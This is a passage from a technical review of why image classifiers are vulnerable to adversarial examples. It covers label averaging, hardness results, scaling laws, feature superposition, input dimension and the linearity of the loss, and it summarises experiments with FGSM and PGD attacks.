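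Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels can prevent the averaging. If the network is trained to identify each input's cluster, not only the cluster's sign, gradient descent learns each centre separately and reaches the best possible order of robustness. This robustness depends on gradient descent as well as the labels, because some networks that identify every cluster correctly are still fragile.

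To test the idea on real images, Li and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one network on the two group labels and another on the original ten, then used the second network's outputs to choose between the same two groups. The network trained on ten labels was more accurate under 2-norm PGD attacks, as it was on MNIST when the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. This agrees with the theory, although richer labels could also help in other ways. The improvement is limited, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on all ten labels and still classify practically no images correctly under attack at 8/255. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may also merge the many localised features of an object into one fragile feature, but they have proved this kind of averaging only for clusters.

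### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task on which no change to gradient descent would help. A simple linear classifier can learn the task accurately. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but no efficient algorithm in a very broad class can find a classifier that resists even small perturbations.

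The type consists of algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, such as the average brightness of a pixel among cats, and includes logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent. The construction uses two groups of points that are well separated only in a few randomly chosen directions, and gives both groups nearly the same averages as bell-curve noise. The number of averages that any algorithm of this type must request then grows exponentially with the dimension, even if each average is extremely precise. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient algorithms, provided that a standard assumption in cryptography holds. In that paper's task, the robust classifier tolerates perturbations about as large as the examples.

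These proofs show that computation can be the only obstacle, but they don't show that it is for photographs. Their tasks were designed to hide the robust pattern, whereas the shape of a cat isn't hidden this way. Adversarial training finds partly robust image classifiers in a practical amount of time, so the problem can't be completely intractable.

### How far more data and computation go

If data and network size were the main limits, scaling up both should produce robust classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how quickly this happens on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million artificial images from generators of varying quality. For perfectly realistic images, their formula for the loss under attack is

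L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Larger networks reduce the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither affects E. The best use of extra computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate, which suggests that both limit robustness.

The formula predicts slow progress towards a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading processors of the time. Their best network, which reached 73.71%, needed a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes current training methods, and a better method could change the formula's constants.

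To find out whether the ceiling comes from the networks or the test, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four participants could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49% and people 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the network's apparent failure, but a gap of 17 points remains. The human figure is rough because only three researchers took part and the attacks were aimed at a network rather than at people.

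The study also complicates the law of robustness. A network with 79 million parameters was about one percentage point more robust than the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, because it used the same amount of training computation on more images. The law doesn't rule out this result, since it applies to networks that fit the noise in their labels, and networks that train on most images only once have little opportunity to do so.

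Since then, scale alone has not solved the problem. As of June 2026, no network had overtaken the 2024 record. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2%, while a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections. The models also differed in design and training method, so these averages don't isolate the effect of size. They still make a simple shortage of images an unlikely explanation.

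Larger models may at least need less computation to defend, relative to the computation used to train them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training was needed to bring the success rate of attacks on text classifiers, such as spam filters, below 10%. The amount fell from about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. But when the training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target.

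## Features stored in overlapping directions

A network may also be fragile because of the way it stores what it has learned. Each layer outputs a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often assume that a layer represents each feature of an image, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in this space. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a change in one feature alters the readings of others. Researchers call this superposition, and they call the false readings interference. An attacker can make small changes to many features so that the interference adds up to a false reading of the one that matters.

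### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores wheels in the direction (1, 0), fur in the direction (0, 1) and wings halfway between them, in the direction (0.71, 0.71). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in the feature's direction and adds the products. Wheels and fur don't affect each other, because 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. But wheels and wings overlap by 1 × 0.71 + 0 × 0.71 = 0.71, and so do fur and wings. The reading for wings is therefore

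wings + 0.71 × wheels + 0.71 × fur

A car with wheels at 1 has a false wings reading of 0.71. The network can suppress it by subtracting 0.8 and replacing negative results with zero, as a ReLU does. Real wings at 1 still leave a reading of 0.2, which later layers can scale up. If an attacker raises either wheels or fur by 0.1, the reading before subtraction rises to 0.78, and the output is still zero. If the attacker raises both, the reading before subtraction rises to 0.85, so the output is positive and the car appears to have wings.

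Larger layers have smaller overlaps but many more of them. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1. If 400 other features overlap the target feature by this much, and an attacker changes each by 0.02 in whichever direction helps the attack, the target's reading changes by 400 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.8. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only 0.04. Ordinary photographs rarely cause much interference because each contains only a few of the features the network can recognise.

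### Toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements without being explicitly trained to. Each network compresses a list of feature strengths, x, into fewer numbers, Wx, and is trained to rebuild x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With five features and two dimensions, the network stores only the two most important if all five are usually present. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

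The matrix WᵀW contains the overlaps between all pairs of features. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …), so only that feature affects its reading. With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, not an attack limit. An attacker can use these extra entries like the weights of a linear classifier. Elhage and colleagues calculated the best attack directly from the rows, because gradient masking had made attacks by gradient descent unreliable. They limited the perturbation's 2-norm to a tenth of an average input's. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to speculate about how much of this applies to real networks.

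Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was present. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. A gradient attack gave a similar trend, except that vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis describe varying feature frequency as an intervention on superposition, but making features rarer also changes the inputs under attack. They argue that this change in the inputs should make the networks look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active.

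Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a classification task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input through a narrow layer, then calculates a score for each class. The table shows robust accuracy for two widths of this layer.

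| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone doesn't explain the fall, since ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct answer. This is good evidence that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples in a small network.

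The arrangement of the directions also affects which attacks work. In the example with wheels, fur and wings, an attacker who wants to turn a wheels reading into a fur reading gains nothing by changing the wings feature, because it overlaps equally with both. If wings pointed along (0.71, −0.71) instead, reducing that feature would help. Stevinson and colleagues found that independently trained networks chose unrelated arrangements when the inputs were uncorrelated, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. That figure rose to 98% when correlations between the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

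### Image classifiers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer just before the ten class scores and used attacks with a max norm of 2/255. In the table, "overlap" is the average size of the overlap between two class directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Match" is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of the perturbation on the classes not directly involved in the attack, with the predictions based on the overlaps.

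| Dimensions | Overlap | Match | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With two dimensions, the overlaps predict the attack's side effects well. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The strong match is partly unavoidable, because all ten scores depend on the same two numbers.

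The last column is a problem for the theory, because cutting the overlap to a fifth raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. The share of correctly classified images that survived the attack fell from 20% to 15%. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stayed low, so Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability isn't a general effect of reduced capacity. But the same results show that overlap between class directions in the last layer isn't what makes these networks fragile. Earlier layers could still store features in superposition, which the experiment didn't control.

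### Where the harmful weights come from

Interference and the linear explanation use the same arithmetic, in which many small contributions add up because the attacker chooses their signs. Stevinson and colleagues derive the best perturbation for moving their toy network from class a to class b:

η ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a)

Here Wₑ contains the weights into the narrow layer, and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. PGD found almost the same perturbations as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is weak evidence for superposition. The toy network is linear from input to scores, and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so it would hold for a linear network without any overlap. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note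 that the formula alone doesn't identify superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

Superposition helps explain why training produces weights that leave a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, which the 2014 derivation does not explain. In the toy models, a layer has fewer dimensions than features, so the value it gives for one feature depends partly on unrelated features. More training data may not remove this dependence, because storing extra features with some interference can still give the lowest average error.

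However, superposition can't be necessary for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression model has no hidden layer, so it has no stored features that could overlap, yet FGSM fooled it on almost every digit. Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition is only one sufficient cause, and suggest that it may be the main one when a network has little capacity relative to the number of features it needs.

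Interference also differs from the fragile predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, because it doesn't have to carry information about the label. Fur doesn't predict wings, yet adding fur can make a network falsely detect wings. Interference alone would fit Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool a network but leave a new network trained on them knowing almost nothing about the true classes. But it doesn't explain why networks trained on ordinary PGD perturbations with seemingly wrong labels can classify real photographs.

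Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks combine features that are useful in themselves. The arithmetic makes this plausible. In the example with 400 overlaps of 0.1, the best perturbation under the 2-norm changes the target feature ten times as much as any other feature. A fifth of its effect comes from the target feature, which may well predict the label, and the other four fifths come from interference. A new network could learn from the change in the target feature. None of these experiments measures how much of a real attack's effect comes from each source.

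### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If superposition makes networks fragile, adversarial training should reduce it, and in Gorton and Lewis's toy models it did. The average interference between features was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the training must also have helped in some other way. Elhage and colleagues had found that eliminating superposition required training against attacks with 80% of the input's 2-norm, far larger than a person would overlook.

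The way features per dimension are measured adds to the doubt. The measure is the sum of all squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, which works if every stored feature's direction has a length of about 1. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the result. Adversarial training could therefore lower the measure partly by shrinking the weights, without moving the directions apart. Gorton and Lewis did find that the arrangements looked strikingly similar before and after adversarial training.

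Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition as a by-product of dropping fragile features. In toy models of the same size, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, using the weak ones to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training removed none at the two highest levels. The remaining 30 features still had to share 20 dimensions, so superposition fell but did not disappear.

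The design of the data made this result likely. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the length of the whole input. With the published settings, the perturbation is more than four times as large as the highest value a weak feature can take. A network under such an attack could hardly recover the weak features, however it stored them. The experiment shows that adversarial training can lower superposition by removing features, but it doesn't show that lower superposition makes the network robust.

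Measuring superposition in a real network is harder, because nobody has a list of its features. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that were adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder could rebuild its activations with a given number of active features. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, and could think of no other explanation. But a robust classifier might have simpler activations because it ignores fine texture, whether or not its features overlap less. Shi and colleagues also say that untested confounding factors limit the result.

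Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features in ResNet18's last stage. Clean images activated 126 on average and PGD examples 351, which fits the idea that attacks work through many features at once. But FGSM examples activated only 128, and FGSM usually fools undefended networks too.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can even increase the number of features a network uses. They calculate each candidate feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

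F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 128 if 128 features have equal shares of the activation, and much smaller if a few of them account for most of it. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, which correlated with reference values at 0.94 in toy models.

On handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, adversarial training increased F by up to 100% when the network had to distinguish only two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% with ten classes. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. At a quarter of the normal width, F no longer rose in the deep layers. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those without it have to drop some. The ImageNet result of Gorton and Lewis could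 fit this pattern, since distinguishing 1,000 classes places much heavier demands on a network of that size.

These findings contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They are weaker evidence about interference, because F measures how evenly the activation is spread over the candidate features, not how much their directions overlap. A network could add features while keeping the most important ones further apart. A direct test would reduce superposition in an ordinary image classifier without adversarial training and measure whether robust accuracy rises. Gorton and Lewis had no method for this. Bereska and colleagues suggest changing the network's units to discourage overlap.

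## Whether more input dimensions make a network more fragile

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies that larger images should be easier to attack, because the attacker can add up more small changes. The total effect, εmn, grows with n, the number of input values. But this helps the attacker only if the total grows faster than the activation it has to overturn. If the activations produced by ordinary photographs grow just as fast, a network for large images is no more fragile than one for small images, and high dimension does not explain adversarial examples.

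### The ratio objection

Tanay and Griffin point out that the activation wᵀx, like the attacker's change to it, is a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays constant. Suppose someone enlarges an image by replacing every pixel with four copies and gives each copy the original pixel's weight. Every score becomes four times as large, but an attacker can also change it by four times as much, so the change needed at each pixel is the same as before.

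They tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels with linear interpolation, which fills the gaps between the original pixels with intermediate values. They also added a little random noise to both versions. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. But the large digits have 51 times as many pixels. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of pixels gives nearly the same typical change per pixel, 4.6/28 = 0.164 for the small digits and 31/200 = 0.155 for the large ones, or about 40 storage levels in both cases.

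This is good evidence that more input dimensions alone don't make a linear classifier more fragile. However, interpolated pixels add no new information. A photograph taken at a higher resolution shows finer detail, such as the texture of fur, and some of that detail may consist of the fragile predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The enlarged digits can't show how such patterns would affect a classifier.

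### Random weights give a square root

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues agree that Goodfellow's calculation needs a correction, but they still conclude that larger inputs make networks more fragile. Engineers normally start training from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs a unit has. This keeps signals at roughly the same strength from layer to layer. A unit with n inputs then has weights of about 1/√n, so the average weight m is not constant but shrinks as the image grows. The attacker's effect on the unit is

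ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n

The activation itself does not grow with n. Random weights are unrelated to the image, so most of the n terms in wᵀx cancel, and if a typical pixel value is 1, the activation is also about 1. With ε = 0.01, an attacker can change the activation by 0.28 for a handwritten digit, 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.9 for an ImageNet photograph. The attack would rarely succeed on the digit but almost always on the photograph.

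The table compares how each quantity grows with n in the three arguments.

| Argument | Assumption | Attacker's effect | Activation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | The average weight stays the same | n | not considered | – |
| Tanay and Griffin | Weights and pixel values keep the same distribution | n | n | constant |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | Weights are random and shrink as 1/√n | √n | constant | √n |

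The last two rows differ in how well the weights line up with the images. The size of the weights doesn't matter, because multiplying them all by a constant changes the attacker's effect and the activation by the same factor. If the weights match a pattern in the image, as a good digit classifier's do, most terms have the same sign and the activation grows in proportion to n. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and the attacker's effect grows faster than the activation as n increases. Which row describes real networks therefore depends on how training changes their random starting weights.

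Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root relationship also holds for untrained networks with many layers. The derivative of a class score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths through the network between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU on it is off. On average, each unit on a path divides the squared contribution by the unit's number of inputs. Wider layers therefore make each path's squared contribution smaller but also create more paths. These two effects cancel exactly, so the average squared derivative is 1/n regardless of the number of layers or their widths.

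The proof covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks but not those with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. It also assumes that half the ReLUs are off, independently of the weights. Much smaller initial weights would not be a practical remedy, because the signal would fade in a deep network and training would fail.

Average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with their mean, is an exception. Averaging over *a* values uses weights of 1/*a*, which are smaller than the usual 1/√*a*. According to the theory, if a network shrinks the image only by averaging, its vulnerability should not depend on *n*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks of each type on CIFAR-10 and found that those with average pooling were more robust than the alternatives, with nearly the same accuracy. But the gain was smaller than predicted, because training increased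 these networks' gradients about tenfold.

### What remains after training

To test whether the square-root dependence holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters for every image size, and spread out the filters so that each covered the same share of the picture at every size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. The sum of the absolute input gradients on test images grew linearly with √n, and attacks succeeded more often on larger images.

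The attacks in this experiment changed each value by at most 0.08% of the brightness range, which is a fifth of the step between 8-bit levels. Saving the image in 8 bits would erase these changes. The experiment therefore shows how steeply the networks' outputs change near an image, but doesn't measure how well a practical attack would work.

A separate experiment links steepness to vulnerability at a slightly larger scale. The researchers trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with several defences at different strengths, then attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the range, or 1.3 storage levels. Whichever defence they used, the share of images that changed class followed the average size of the gradient almost exactly, as it would if the loss were nearly linear. This is good evidence for changes of about one level, but the usual limit of 8/255 is about six times as large as the change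 they tested.

Enlarging the digits and the CIFAR-10 images added pixels without adding information, yet only the deep networks became more fragile. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 1 and we replace it with two copies. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give every enlarged image its original score, and so do weights of 3 and −2, because the two copies always have the same value. But an attacker can change each copy separately by up to ε. This moves the score by at most ε with the first pair of weights, as before, and by up to 5ε with the second.

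Regularisation makes an SVM split the weight evenly across the copies, because an even split keeps the squared weights small. A deep network starts with random weights on every copy, and nothing in the training images penalises differences between them. If 64 copies of a pixel have weights of equal size and random sign, the weights typically add up to about 8 times one weight, while their absolute values add up to 64 times. The attacker's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 8, which is √64. This is a reconstruction that neither experiment measured, but it agrees with the proof by Melamed and colleagues that training leaves the starting weights unchanged in directions where the data never vary.

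If this is right, enlarging the images does not in itself make a network more fragile, since a classifier that averaged the copied pixels would be exactly as robust as one for the small images. Adversarial training had nearly this effect. Stronger PGD training made the gradients grow more slowly with image size, and they stopped growing with it at about the training strength where clean accuracy began to fall. Networks at every image size reached the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, as if they had first shrunk the picture back to 32×32.

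The gradients on the training images also suggest that the growth comes from the starting weights. Even without adversarial training, these gradients shrank during training and stopped depending on image size. The gradients on test images increased and continued to scale with √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial behaviour away from their training images. They also found that training past the point of lowest test loss still improved accuracy slightly but made the networks much more vulnerable.

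The researchers also tested photographs in which the extra pixels carried real detail. They took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, at 256×256 pixels, and reduced them to smaller sizes. Vulnerability again rose with the number of pixels. But adversarially trained networks achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the original photographs than on the reduced ones, so a network can use extra detail to become more robust if its training rewards robustness.

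### Theorems about random networks

The same square root appears as a distance in the theorems about random networks. A perturbation about 1/√n as long as the image can flip the output. That ratio is about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 1/388 for an ImageNet photograph.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that following the gradient in very small steps leads to such a perturbation for most inputs, whatever the inputs look like. In the concentration theorems, by contrast, the fragility comes from the data and affects every classifier. Daniely and Schacham consider cases where a robust classifier exists more interesting, since people evidently solve the task without being fooled.

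Bubeck and colleagues removed the restriction to narrow layers for networks with one hidden layer, and needed only a single gradient step. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to any fixed number of layers. The reason is again that a random network is nearly linear around its input. They also proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with n, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, so no small change can flip its output.

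No real network comes close to meeting the conditions of the multi-layer proof. If the proof's unspecified constant is 1, a network with one hidden layer and ImageNet-sized inputs would need more than 10²⁵⁰ units in its narrowest layer. Simulations are more informative about realistic sizes. Bubeck and colleagues created random networks with one to six hidden layers and looked for a gradient step that changed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 units, they found such a step for each of the 10,000 samples. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but had to be larger.

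For convolutional networks, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that nearby adversarial examples exist, but it didn't show that they exist at the smallest possible distance or give a method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel's 2026 theorem did both, but it applies only if the width doesn't increase too much from one layer to the next. The 2025 result has no such restriction and also covers ReLUs.

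A random network doesn't recognise anything, so an adversarial example for it is only an input at which a meaningless output changes sign. But the theorems do show that standard designs are fragile before training, and more so for larger inputs. The weakness will disappear only if training removes it, and training for accuracy alone does little to encourage that.

Daniely and Schacham trained a few networks with 2 to 8 layers to distinguish odd digits from even ones, after scaling every image to a 2-norm of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, they found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. The prediction for random networks was about 1, so training had not moved the boundary very far away. The test used only one image size, so it can't show how this distance changes with the input dimension n. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

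### The same photographs at different sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, with 192 networks. They used three collections of large images, one of vegetable seeds, one of dishes of food, and one of AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to one of ten image generators. They reduced the images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the subject stayed the same but the smaller versions lost detail. At each size they trained four network designs, both without a defence and with each of three defences, and looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network on each image.

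They report the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Taking the square root gives a typical change per value, which the next table shows in storage levels for the most robust network at each size.

| Images | 64×64 pixels | 400×400 pixels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 times |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 times |
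| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 | 0.45 | 4.8 times |

The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the square-root rule predicts a reduction of about 6.2 times (√39), while Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio would mean no reduction. The most robust networks fall between these two predictions. Undefended networks vary much more, with reductions from about 2.6 to 11.5 times on the food and AI-generated pictures, depending on the design. Fragility clearly increased with image size in these tests, but no single power of n describes the increase.

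An attacker who wanted one particular wrong label also needed a smaller change on larger images. At 400×400 pixels, the typical change per value was only 1.5 to 2 times as large as the change needed to produce any wrong label.

The study can't separate the effect of the number of pixels from the effect of the detail they show. The results on pictures from image generators suggest that detail is part of the cause. Telling two generators apart probably depends on faint traces, and the most robust networks lost more robustness on this task than on the other two. The number of inputs to the network can't be the whole cause. One of the four designs uses CLIP, which first resizes every picture to 224×224. Its input layer was the same in every test, but it still became easier to fool as the pictures got larger. The only changes were in the detail in the picture and the number of values the attacker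 could control.

### How many dimensions an attacker needs

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) varied how much of the input the attacker could change, while keeping the network and the images fixed. For each image, they picked a random set of pixel values, ran PGD on those values alone and recorded whether the network misclassified the result. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, and smaller networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

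Under the max norm, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by the share of values that the attacker controls. Changing a tenth of the values by up to 10/255 works about as well as changing all of them by up to 1/255. At a given ε, success dropped sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. Under the 2-norm, the success rate depended on ε times the square root of the share, which agrees with the square-root rule of Fawzi and colleagues.

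Both rules follow from a linear classifier. An attacker who controls a random tenth of the inputs controls, on average, a tenth of the total absolute weight, so ε has to be ten times as large to produce the same change. The rule also held closely for deep networks attacked with many steps, which supports the view that they are close to linear at the relevant scale. In a formula based on the concentration theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, success would depend on ε alone under both norms. Godfrey and colleagues do not call this a contradiction, because the theorem gives only a bound and its authors did not design it to predict success rates.

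Within one network, the attacker's power grows in proportion to the number of values under attack, as in the original εmn. This is consistent with the square root that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found, because giving an attacker more pixels of the same image leaves the weights and the activation unchanged, whereas a network built for larger images starts with smaller weights. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that restricting an attacker to some of the dimensions is effectively the same as giving the network an input with only that many. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't train networks on the same images at different sizes.

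### What would settle the question

To settle whether the number of pixels or the detail in them makes networks fragile, researchers could train the same network design on three versions of the same photographs: the originals, reduced copies, and reduced copies enlarged back to the original size. The enlarged copies have as many pixels as the originals but no more detail than the reduced ones. If networks trained on the enlarged copies were as fragile as those trained on the originals, the number of pixels would be responsible. If they were only as fragile as those trained on the reduced copies, the detail would be responsible. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images and reduced ImageNet photographs, but did not do both to the same pictures.

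Another test would change the starting weights. If leftover random weights cause the growth with √n, starting a network with similar weights on neighbouring pixels should remove much of that growth on enlarged images, even without adversarial training. Both experiments would be more useful if they also reported the gap between the two highest class scores on typical images, which measures how far those images are from changing class, and the attacker's effect on that gap. The original disagreement was about the ratio of these two quantities, but most experiments since then have measured only the gradient or the attack's success.

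## Whether networks are too linear or too curved

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, but later researchers made networks more robust by making them more linear. The 2014 claim suggests two predictions. If the loss is close to linear across the changes an attacker is allowed to make, an attack with one gradient step should do almost as much damage as one with many. If linearity causes the vulnerability, robust networks should be less linear near the images than ordinary ones. Experiments partly confirm the first prediction. They contradict the second, which is possible because a linear function is dangerous only if it is also steep.

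### One step against many

If the loss were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, so PGD would keep moving in the same direction and end where FGSM ends. Mądry and colleagues compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of the larger of their two network designs.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
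| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

One step fools the ordinary network on about two-thirds of the images it had classified correctly, and many steps fool it on almost all of them. The gradient at the image is therefore a useful but far from perfect guide to the network's weak points at this distance. It works better on handwritten digits, where FGSM alone cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on a small network trained on pictures of clothes. With ordinary training, failures peaked sharply at the first step, which covered only a quarter of the attack limit.

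Mądry and colleagues also found that the loss is not exactly linear. When they restarted PGD from random points around an image, the runs ended far apart, in almost perpendicular directions, with lower loss in between. On a linear loss, they would all have ended at the same worst point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient, which would lower a linear loss. The perturbations matched the gradient less well as ε grew. At small ε, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD. The linear approximation is therefore best for the smallest perturbations and already poor for many images at ε = 8/255.

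### How training on one step defeats one step

The network trained on FGSM examples is more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones because of label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the network has learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only at the point that FGSM reaches. It can do this by making the loss less steep all around the image, which would give real robustness, or by bending the loss so that FGSM's single step ends where the loss is low. Suppose that, along the gradient direction, the loss rises until the pixels have changed by 4 storage levels and then falls back to its starting value at 8. FGSM jumps straight to 8 and leaves the loss unchanged, while PGD, taking steps of 2 levels, finds the peak at 4.

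Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured this bending as the largest gap between the true loss and its linear prediction:

γ = maximum over allowed η of | L(x + η) − L(x) − ηᵀ∇ₓL(x) |

They trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples made with different numbers of steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, which is very large given that guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1. Robust accuracy was 0.0% with one or two steps, 45.91% with four and 46.14% with sixteen.

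### Catastrophic overfitting

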